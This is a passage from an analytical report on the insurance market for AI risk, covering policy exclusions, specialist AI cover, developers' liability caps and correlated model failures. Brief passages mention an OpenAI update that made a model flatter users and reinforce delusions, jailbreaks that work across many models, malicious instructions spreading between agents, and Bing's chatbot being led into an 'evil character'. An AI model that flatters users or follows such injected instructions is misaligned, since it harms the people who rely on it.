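| Cancellation during the term | Airlines' war cover, 2001; Gulf war-risk cover, 2026 | Not under an occurrence policy; possibly under a claims-made policy if nobody has claimed yet | Notice clauses; state laws, which often exempt surplus lines |
| Non-renewal | US liability insurance, 1985–86 | Same as for cancellation | Notice periods |
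| New exclusion | Terrorism, 2001–02 | Same as for cancellation | Regulators' approval of licensed insurers' wording |
| Exhausted limits | AerCap's aircraft in Russia; asbestos | Yes, for any loss above the limit | The size of the limit; courts' counting of occurrences |
| Refusal or rescission | US mortgage insurers after 2008 | Yes | Proof that false information mattered; damages for bad faith |
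| Insolvency | Bond insurers after 2008 | Yes, in part or in full | Capital rules; state funds, with large gaps |

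## What AI developers and deployers can insure today

No AI failure has yet produced claims across a whole sector, so no AI insurer has had to choose between paying such claims and leaving the market before they arrive. Many insurers have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sell new policies that explicitly cover AI failures. A deployer can probably buy enough of this new cover for a single ordinary lawsuit, but the largest developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe.

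### OpenAI and Anthropic

By October 2025 OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report whose sources disagreed about the exact amount, as Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes. CSIS also gives $300m, but appears to be repeating the same report. If the figure is right, it is a fifth of the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. OpenAI then faced copyright claims from The New York Times and a group of authors, and a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. If the $300m is an aggregate limit, all these claims would draw on it.

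Insurers are reluctant to offer more. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, cited by Leung and colleagues, explained that they might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a developer's mistake that caused losses at many others. An insurer may already cover hundreds of companies that run OpenAI's models. If it also insures OpenAI, one faulty model could bring claims from both OpenAI and its customers.

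OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, meaning setting aside its own money for claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that the money would come from the roughly $60bn OpenAI had raised from investors. Large companies often self-insure through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The captive collects premiums from its parent, holds capital under a regulator's supervision, and can buy reinsurance.

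A captive has no reason to drop its parent just because the whole sector looks weak, so the parent would avoid the sudden loss of cover that suppliers faced in 2008. But a captive doesn't pool the parent's losses with anyone else's. The parent's shareholders still bear whatever part of a claim reinsurers don't pay, and reinsurers can decline to renew.

Anthropic filed a registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. It told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed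 Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because it is consistent with Kalinich's account and the size of OpenAI's cover.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. The company has also given indemnities, which are promises to bear someone else's losses, with no upper limit. Its liability under them could therefore exceed any insurance policy it buys to cover them.

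Accounts differ on who paid for Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay it from its balance sheet, which suggests that insurers contributed nothing. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, says only that Anthropic was using internal resources to help fund it. Sellers, writing after the registration statement came out, says insurance did not fully pay for it. The last two accounts are consistent with insurers paying part of the settlement and Anthropic paying the rest. CSIS's version is probably a simplification, though the insurers' share may have been small.

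Anthropic could have paid the whole settlement itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131bn, and the settlement is little more than 1% of that. A developer this rich has little need of insurance against a lawsuit of that size.

A catastrophe would be different because a serious failure of Anthropic's models could reduce its revenue and new investment just as injured people began to sue. Anthropic presumably expects to use that money to meet most of its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz also counts, at roughly $800bn. An outside insurer's ability to pay depends much less on how Anthropic is doing, so $1bn of insurance is worth more to victims than a promise of $1bn from the company.

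### What developers' contracts leave with their customers

A deployer might expect the developer to compensate it when a model fails, but the contract usually allows for very little. Developers commonly limit what they owe a business customer to about the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a model that advises its own customers, and a faulty update costs those customers $5m. The company may owe the full $5m but can recover no more than $200,000 from the developer, or 4% of the loss. (These figures are illustrative.)

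The cap on the developer's liability also limits what the deployer's insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it can't recover more than the policyholder could have. If the same update harms the customers of a thousand deployers, their insurers pay the claims and can recover almost nothing from the developer.

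CSIS says these caps push risk from developers to deployers, and then to consumers. The risk is likely to reach consumers when a deployer has also capped its own liability, or has too little money or insurance to pay.

Even with a modest cap on each contract, a developer could owe more than it can insure if many customers claimed at once, because the caps together come to about a year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and $16.8bn in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. If all this revenue came from customers with a twelve-month cap, and each had a valid claim that reached the cap, Anthropic would owe more than $33bn. In this extreme example, insurance of $300m would pay less than 1% of the total.

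A cap also binds only the parties to the contract. A pedestrian injured by a machine that runs on a developer's model has not agreed to any cap and could sue the developer directly, although proving that the model was at fault might be hard.

Intellectual property is the main exception to this allocation of risk. Developers often promise to defend business customers against claims that a model or its output infringes copyright, and to pay any damages. Google Cloud introduced such a promise in 2023, according to Leung and colleagues. Developers would therefore bear many of the costs of widespread copyright claims, whereas deployers and their insurers would bear most losses from bad advice or an AI system's mistaken payments.

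### Policies written for AI

Leung and colleagues list fourteen products with affirmative AI cover, which expressly names AI failures as insured losses. Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell four of the best known. The last column of the table shows how many of 55 AI threats each product appears to cover, based on its sellers' public statements.

| Product | What it covers | On sale since | Threats apparently covered |
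|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model's failure to perform as guaranteed | 2018 | 12 |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for AI errors, including hallucination | April 2025 | 30 |
| AIUC AI Liability | Liability for failures of AI agents | July 2025 | 44 |
| Testudo AI Liability | AI liability, including hallucination | January 2026 | 22 |

Hallucination here means a false statement that a model presents as fact. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as placing an order, instead of only answering questions.

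Munich Re's product is the narrowest and differs most from ordinary liability insurance. The company that sells an AI tool guarantees its customers an agreed level of performance. If the tool misses that level, the seller owes them compensation, which Munich Re covers. The main danger is model drift, in which a model gets worse because the data it processes in use no longer resembles its training data. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

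Suppose the seller of an AI tool guarantees 95% accuracy. If accuracy falls to 90%, customers can claim without proving that anyone was careless. But if accuracy stays at 96% and one mistake leads to an expensive lawsuit, the tool has still met the guarantee, so the seller or its customer would need a liability policy such as those from Armilla, AIUC and Testudo.

Armilla raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. AIUC offers $50m and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialist market at about $25m to $50m per policyholder, which would easily cover the deployer's $5m loss. OpenAI's reported cover is six times AIUC's limit, and a developer insuring a $1.5bn settlement would need thirty policies the size of AIUC's, each from an insurer willing to share the same risk.

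In a sector-wide failure, an insurer's right to cancel matters as much as the policy limit. Buyers cannot learn much about that right from advertising, and Leung and colleagues point out that insurers generally do not publish their contract wording. Liability cover for professional and technology errors is usually claims-made, and specialist AI policies are likely to follow that practice. If so, a deployer whose insurer declined to renew after a bad year could also lose cover for harm that had already occurred.

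The structure of Armilla, AIUC and Testudo adds to the uncertainty because they are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Much of their backing comes from insurers in the Lloyd's market in London. These insurers mostly sell in the United States as surplus lines insurers, so state limits on cancellation often do not apply. Backers can also usually end an agent's authority to sell new policies. Existing policies would continue, but buyers might have nobody to renew with.

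When a failure starts with the developer, it matters for coverage whether one deployer or thousands make claims. Leung and colleagues find that AIUC's public materials don't address foundation model concentration, the dependence of many companies on a few developers. They take this to mean that a single deployer could still argue that its policy covers the resulting loss. None of the products they studied covers the combined losses when one developer's failure affects many policyholders. That protection would have to go mainly to the insurers themselves, probably as reinsurance.

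### Exclusions that insurers have filed

Most companies rely on general liability, professional liability and cyber policies instead of buying a specialist AI policy. Many of these policies do not mention AI, and insurers call any cover they provide for it silent cover. CSIS says that such policies are generally agreed to cover AI, but Leung and colleagues are more cautious because the outcome can depend on disputed wording. For example, a lawyer who files a document with citations invented by AI may have made an ordinary professional error, but the insurer may still argue that the policy was never meant to cover software that invents citations.

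Insurers can settle any dispute over whether a policy covers AI by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusion forms for general liability policies, and these forms took effect on 1 January 2026. They remove cover for losses arising out of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Any insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt them.

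W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further in late 2025, when it filed what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability and fiduciary liability (which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans). Leung and colleagues judge that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. A separate Berkley filing excludes the use, deployment or development of AI from cover under general liability and other lines.

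Verisk's forms apply to general liability policies, which are usually occurrence policies, so injuries that happened before the exclusion was added stay covered. The policy types in Berkley's first filing are usually claims-made, so a new exclusion could also remove cover for past mistakes that have not yet led to a claim.

AI agents make the choice of exclusion wording harder. If an agent pays a false invoice, an insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI because a language model made the decision. The policyholder could reply that the payment caused the loss and that no generated text or image did any harm. Berkley's wording leaves less room for this argument because it excludes the use of AI more generally. Insurers that prefer Verisk's narrower approach but do not want to cover agents have good reason to exclude them by name.

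More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial are among the companies that filed in 2025 and 2026. The number of filings and the approval rate of more than 80%, which CSIS takes from the news outlet The Information, don't measure how often insurers use the exclusions. An insurer with an approved exclusion can add it to every policy, to none, or only to those of customers who cannot show that they manage AI carefully. CSIS describes insurers as securing an option, and says the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are normal.

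Approvals may also show only part of the change, because surplus lines insurers generally do not need them. Trade publications expect Chubb, Zurich and Allianz to restrict generative AI, but Leung and colleagues do not count the expected restrictions as exclusions because no filed wording is public.

### Measuring the market

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to map what insurers cover. They drew up a grid of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: the fourteen AI products, six ordinary kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public materials, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code for any they couldn't settle.

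| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share where there is a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Nine products covered copyright and other intellectual property infringement, which was among the most widely covered threats, and eight covered hallucination. No product expressly covered shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools their employer has not approved.

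The study shows which threats insurers are willing to name, but its totals are a weak guide to how much cover companies have. If an insurer claimed on its website that a product covered hallucination, the coders counted it as covered, regardless of the contract's terms. Leung and colleagues accept that this makes their count of covered threats an upper bound. Each item also counts equally, so a new specialist product has the same weight as standard cyber insurance, which far more companies buy.

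The finding that slightly more than half of the positions offer cover also depends on one contestable decision about one item. The coders counted Verisk's forms as excluding only three threats, although they say that a literal reading would exclude many more. If the forms excluded 39 threats, as Berkley's does, and the additional 36 had previously counted as having no position, exclusions would rise from 91 to 127 and the share expressly covered would fall from 52.7% to 48.9%.

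The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, looked at whether generative AI is insurable at all. Its 2025 assessment used criteria that Berliner set out in 1982, which ask, for example, whether losses are random, whether the largest possible loss is bearable and whether the premium is affordable. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of the nine criteria outright:

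- maximum possible loss, because nobody can put a reliable ceiling on it
- loss frequency, because insurers have too little experience of claims
- information asymmetry, because the policyholder knows much more about its AI systems than the insurer does

CSIS is inconsistent about the other six. In its summary it describes five as under strain, which would mean generative AI meets the sixth, but in its main findings it says all six are at risk. The three failures are the same in both versions and are the more important part of the assessment.

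Leung and colleagues reach a milder conclusion for many risks because they rate each one separately, against six insurability criteria adapted from Berliner's. Hallucination meets all six, but the dependence of many companies on a few models fails three, because the losses are not independent, they have no clear maximum, and a workable premium is hard to find.

The risks rated here partly overlap. If a chatbot invents a refund policy for one shop, the loss is small and insurable. If a faulty update makes the same model invent refund policies for thousands of shops, each shop still has a hallucination claim, but all the losses share one cause. The good rating for hallucination therefore holds only if deployments fail independently.

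### Leaving before the loss

Insurers have filed many of their AI exclusions before any AI loss on the scale of the events that led them to restrict other kinds of cover. Credit insurers cut buyer limits when a recession was already under way, and insurers excluded terrorism after paying for the September 2001 attacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and led to disputes over policies that had never mentioned cyber attacks. Lloyd's then required its insurers to either cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly, and by 2020 this requirement applied to all reinsurance of property portfolios.

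Insurers do have some losses to react to. CSIS cites data from Testudo showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits, and a cumulative count can only rise, so the percentage may exaggerate the trend. The $1.5bn settlement is harder to dismiss. But these are mostly separate disputes over individual companies' conduct, and they do not explain why an insurer would exclude AI from a small engineering firm's policy. Uncertainty about future claims is a better explanation.

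Early exclusions are in some ways better for policyholders than the cuts of 2008, because they come with warning. A deployer that reads its renewal offer knows that AI is no longer covered and can look for a specialist policy or use AI less, whereas a supplier in 2008 could lose its cover on a buyer mid-year. But the exclusion also applies in good years, when a credit insurer would have kept paying for isolated defaults. If exclusions become normal, most deployers could already be without AI cover when a sector-wide failure happens.

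Some insurers are also adding AI cover. CFC, a British specialist, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. HSB, owned by Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. Google Cloud's insurance programme for its customers, founded with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, added AI in May 2025. Some insurers are adding AI cover in one line while preparing to restrict it in another. AXA XL has offered a generative AI extension to its cyber policies since October 2024, but trade publications expect it to restrict AI in its liability cover.

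Leung and colleagues therefore seem right that insurers are choosing which AI risks to cover rather than leaving the market altogether. Insurers are more willing to cover named failures at companies they can examine. Beazley, for instance, now asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI before offering them cover.

New products and higher limits show that insurers want some of this business, but a limit per policyholder does not show how much an insurer could pay if many policyholders claimed at once. Suppose a specialist insurer sells 200 policies with $50m limits to companies that all use the same model. If a fault in that model used up every limit, the insurer would owe $10bn, which it could pay only if it had arranged enough capital or reinsurance beforehand.

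## Whether many insured AI systems could fail together

An insurer whose clients all use one AI model is in trouble only if something can harm many of those clients' customers at about the same time. A fault at a shared provider could do that, and so could a weakness common to many models, a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once, or harmful interaction among AI agents. Insuring clients that use different providers limits an insurer's exposure to any one provider, but does much less against the other three risks.

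### Four routes to simultaneous claims

When a developer changes a model, the change can reach all its customers within hours. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues use this case to show that a harmful change need not be an accident. A provider can also go offline or retire a model that many companies depend on. Companies may also share suppliers other than model developers. Researchers found a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on.

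Some weaknesses affect models from many developers. A single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) may work on several of these models, and malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated such attacks but that none has yet caused a major loss.

A court ruling could produce claims without any technical failure. Suppose a country's highest court decides that companies are bound by whatever their chatbots promise. Every deployer there would be exposed on the same day, whichever model it used. Courts usually apply such rulings to past conduct too, so some claims could fall under occurrence policies sold years earlier. George Priest blamed a broadly similar change in the law for the American liability crisis of 1985–86. But a ruling normally applies in only one country or state, so an insurer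 with clients in several is less exposed.

Agents that each work as intended can also do harm together, as when trading programs reacted to one another and caused a sudden market crash. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues give this as a small example of a feedback loop nobody designed. They say that such incidents have been short-lived and have caused no catastrophic losses, and they estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study the problem full-time. Insurers therefore have very little information on which to base a price.

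### How many companies share a provider

Trout and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that three providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. The figure is rough, and they do not date it. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of the market, which could be quite different from a share of deployments, because one large customer may spend as much as a thousand small ones. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on these three.

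Even if the 80% figure were exact, an insurer could learn little from it about its worst case, which depends on how the three providers divide that share. If they had equal shares, a fault at one could reach about 27% of deployments, but a fault at a provider with 60% could reach more than twice as many. An insurer also needs to know the providers' shares among its own clients, who may all be in an industry that prefers one provider.

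### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Insuring clients that use different AI providers protects an insurer only if the providers' models go wrong on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

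| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

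However, two unrelated models will often agree more than random choice would predict if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) therefore accounted for the difficulty of each question and answer option in the comparison. (Garg worked on both papers.) With this change, most of the excess agreement in the Helm data disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

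The correction may remove too much, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will treat the question as hard. OpenAI's models seemed to fail independently when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but their failures seemed correlated again once the analysis included other companies' models. In the more varied Hugging Face data, some shared errors remained after the correction and seemed to follow model families and common contributors.

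If two clients' models give the same dangerous advice, an insurer receives two claims, whether the question was hard or the models had learned from the same bad source. This disagreement matters to the insurer mainly because the cause affects what it can do about the risk. Choosing clients with differently built models helps if the problem is shared training, but not if the question is too hard for every model.

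The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the usual formula for correlated averages, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Among six leading models, those from different providers were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another.

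Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they measured with a separate group of smaller models, and the correlation among the leading models' errors hardly changed. This method avoids the circularity in Jo and colleagues' approach. However, the leading models' errors had almost no correlation with those of the smaller models, so difficulty for the smaller models may be a poor guide to difficulty for the leading ones.

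Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, provide some evidence that insurers could reduce the risk of joint failure by covering a mix of models. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. After allowing for tempting wrong answers, they found that pairs whose writing was least alike in structure had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. An insurer might therefore learn more about this risk from testing models than from checking which company made them.

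AI may also be replacing varied human mistakes with more similar ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Insurers of accountants have always relied on different accountants making different mistakes in different years, which becomes less safe to assume if the accountants all consult similar models.

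However, all these tests ask every model the same question, whereas deployers' systems mostly answer different ones. A shared misconception about one drug leads to many claims only if many systems give advice on that drug. Two clients' losses are therefore probably much less correlated than these experiments suggest, except when many systems have to deal with the same new tax rule or kind of fraud in the same month. A faulty update from one provider could more easily cause losses for many clients at once, because it can change a model's answers to many kinds of question.

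### What software failures have cost insurers

No sector-wide AI failure has yet produced a measured loss, so the best comparisons come from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4bn, with cyber insurance covering no more than 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put the worldwide insured loss at $400m to $1.5bn, or roughly 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums.

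| Event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4bn (Fortune 500 only) | $300m to $1.5bn |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | $500m to $650m (US companies only) | $38m to $581m |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No estimate | Under $100m to $700m |

*CrowdStrike* (Wood, 2024) reports the lowest CrowdStrike figure, which comes from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. The Amazon figures come from Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) and Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*. Modelling firms and brokers made all these estimates soon after each outage. A year after the CrowdStrike outage, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that its financial effect on insurers had been negligible, but also called it a "close call".

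Insurers lost relatively little, partly because large companies bear the first part of a loss themselves and often have low coverage limits. Guy Carpenter also found that the failure affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. But it hit a quarter of the Fortune 500, including all six airlines on the list, which lost about $143m each on average. An insurer with mostly large clients could have done much worse than the market as a whole.

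The Microsoft outage is the closest case from 2026 with loss figures. It cut users off from the company's Copilot AI assistant as well as from email, according to Owens (2026) in *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally puts cloud concentration risk back*, but a network upgrade caused it. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) describes severe disruption lasting about 18 hours, longer than the 8 to 12 hours that policyholders commonly wait before such cover begins. CyberCube still expected an insured loss below $100m because most users lost time rather than revenue and could find other ways to work.

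AI services now fail often. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had interruptions within a few hours on 3 September 2026, and that outside monitoring also showed errors at Gemini. No modelling firm appears to have published a loss estimate for that day. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports the number of days on which American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. Across four major AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

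Outages have been frequent but have not caused large insured losses, which suggests that they are not the main danger to liability insurers. The cyber figures mostly concern policyholders' own lost income, and the waiting period in cyber policies excludes short interruptions. Liability insurance normally has no waiting period, so a model that gives harmful advice for ten minutes could lead to a valid claim.

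### Backups, several model families and fast repair

Trout and colleagues give three reasons why a fault might spread less widely than the concentration figures imply. Each large provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over, and developers repair faults quickly.

A backup works well in an outage because the software can detect that the main model has stopped responding and send the request to another one. The second provider may be failing too, as the overlapping failures of September 2026 show, but most outages affect one provider at a time. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer, however, the software detects no failure and doesn't switch to the backup. For example, when a chatbot promises customers a warranty they don't have, the deployer's monitoring shows it working normally.

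A deployer could instead have a second model check every answer. This helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 8% of the time and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. When the first model is wrong, the second will also be wrong about 60% of the time, so the check catches only about 40% of errors. If the errors were independent, it would catch 92%.

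Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On other tasks a panel is more useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all agreed on a wrong answer in only 4 of 198 problems, or about 2%. In one, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A deployer that sent every disagreement to a person could therefore avoid many errors, though it would need several models and some staff time.

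Fast repair limits how long a fault can cause harm. Trout and colleagues contrast this with toxic substances, where harm can build up for decades before anyone files a claim. But a repair doesn't undo advice a model has already given or payments it has already made, and the developer has to learn of the fault before it can fix it. The same system that delivers a repair to every customer in an afternoon can also deliver a new fault just as fast.

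Having several model families probably does the most to keep insured systems from failing together. If half of an insurer's clients use one family and half use another, a bad update to one reaches only half of them. The insurer can count on this only if it knows which model each client uses, and clients can switch without telling it.

### A shared defect among 2,000 deployers

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 deployers that each pay a premium of $150,000 a year, for a total of $300m. Of these deployers, 800 (40%) use the same model. A defect in that model leads a quarter of the 800 to harm their customers, and each of those deployers claims $3m. The insurer receives 200 claims totalling $600m, twice its yearly premium income.

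The table varies the share of the model's users that the defect affects. The last column assumes that the event has a 1-in-20 chance of happening each year and that the insurer holds enough capital to pay for it in full, at the 15% return used by Busse and colleagues. That column ignores reinsurance. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of the model's users affected | Claims | Total claims | Multiple of yearly premium | Yearly cost of covering the event |
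|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | $120m | 0.4 | $23m |
| 12.5% | 100 | $300m | 1 | $58m |
| 25% | 200 | $600m | 2 | $116m |
| 50% | 400 | $1.2bn | 4 | $231m |
| 100% | 800 | $2.4bn | 8 | $462m |

A claim of twice the premium would not necessarily ruin the insurer. If it had foreseen the event, covering it would cost $116m a year and leave $184m for ordinary claims and expenses. At 50% it would have only $69m left, and at 100% the premium would not pay for the event.

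The insurer doesn't know which row to plan for. The CrowdStrike outage reached less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, a share that would mean at most 20 claims and $60m here. It also reached a quarter of the Fortune 500, a share that would mean 500 claims and $1.5bn. Leung and colleagues point out that insurers can relate the cost of a hurricane to its physical intensity, but a faulty model has no obvious scale of severity.

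The insurer could reduce the danger by limiting how many of its clients use any one model. If no more than 10% of them used the same model, the same defect would produce 50 claims and cost $150m. The limit would not protect the insurer from a court ruling that exposed all 2,000 clients to liability.

An insurer could also exclude failures that begin at an upstream provider, or set a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try both before any government scheme appears. Suppose the policies would otherwise cover the full $3m, and that each affected deployer can recover $200,000 from the developer under its contract and has $1m of its own to pay claims. If the policy pays in full, the insurer takes over the right to recover the $200,000.

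| Who pays the $600m (illustrative) | Full cover | $750,000 sublimit | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $560m | $150m | $0 |
| Developer | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Deployers | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Injured customers | $0 | $210m | $360m |

The exclusion saves the insurer $560m, but the developer pays no more than before. All 200 deployers run out of money, and their customers bear most of the loss. The sublimit doesn't keep the deployers solvent either. Each still owes more than it has, so the whole payout goes to the injured customers. The full-cover column applies only if the insurer has arranged the capital to pay.

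How well an exclusion protects the insurer would depend heavily on its wording. Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently manage shared AI failures with low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and with exclusions for events such as large outages at model providers. Neither would protect the insurer here, because each claim is only $3m and the defective model never went offline. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from upstream providers' failures more broadly until they know how to price them.

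A broad exclusion would be harder to apply to a wrong answer than to an outage. The deployer wrote the model's instructions, gave it documents to work from and decided whether anyone would check its output, so the deployer could argue that its own mistakes caused the harm and that the insurer should pay. The insurer would generally have to prove that the exclusion applied, perhaps with evidence that only the developer holds. It could have this dispute 200 times over the same defect, and courts might disagree.

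## Whether insurers could see AI failures in time

Credit insurers stopped covering new sales to Woolworths weeks before it collapsed, which is why they avoided most of the loss. The argument from precedent assumes that AI liability insurers would also notice trouble while most of the harm was still to come. To do that, an insurer would need to know four things:

- how risky a system is before anything goes wrong
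- whether it has started to cause harm
- what is causing the harm
- how many policyholders have the same problem

| What the insurer needs to know | Trade credit insurance | AI liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The risk before a loss | Accounts, payment records, news from other suppliers | Application forms, test scores, the client's description of its controls |
| That a loss has happened | An invoice unpaid after its due date, or an insolvency filing | A complaint or lawsuit, sometimes years later |
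| The cause | The buyer did not pay | The model, the deployer's instructions or data, or a person who failed to check |
| The number of policies affected | The insurer's own list of limits on that buyer | The clients using the faulty model, if the insurer has recorded them |

Credit insurers are weakest at judging risk in advance, because a company's accounts may be months old. They do much better once a buyer stops paying, because the invoice's due date shows that payment is late and their buyer limits show how much they cover on that buyer. Wrong advice from an AI system has no such date to reveal it, so a customer who follows bad tax advice may learn of the mistake only when the tax authority writes two years later.

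### What underwriters know before a loss

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members on 65 ways AI might lead to claims. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and on what terms. Many found the questions difficult. Insurers collect little information about AI when they sell a policy, often can't tell whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business, and have few past claims to learn from.

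Even so, respondents rated clients' safety procedures as inadequate in only 18% of responses. In another 45%, they said the procedures reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, and in 37% they said the procedures were good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss. Trout and colleagues compare this confidence with a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents, and conclude that underwriters seem to underestimate the risk.

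That comparison is weak because the surveys had different questions and respondents. The Lloyd's responses about wrong professional advice give a better reason for doubt. In that scenario, 89% of respondents thought clients managed the risk adequately, although a third did not know whether clients had tested their systems properly. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the exact percentages mean little, but underwriters were evidently confident without much information.

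CSIS regards this lack of information as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. The questions insurers already ask about cyber security don't provide this information. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she found no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Checking a user's identity, for example, does not show whether an AI system gave that user a correct answer.

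Public companies' filings are also a poor substitute for the accounts that credit insurers read. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made to the US securities regulator. Even when risks were sorted into only seven broad kinds, 42% of incidents had no match in the filings. When any mention of AI harm counted as a match, 26% still had none.

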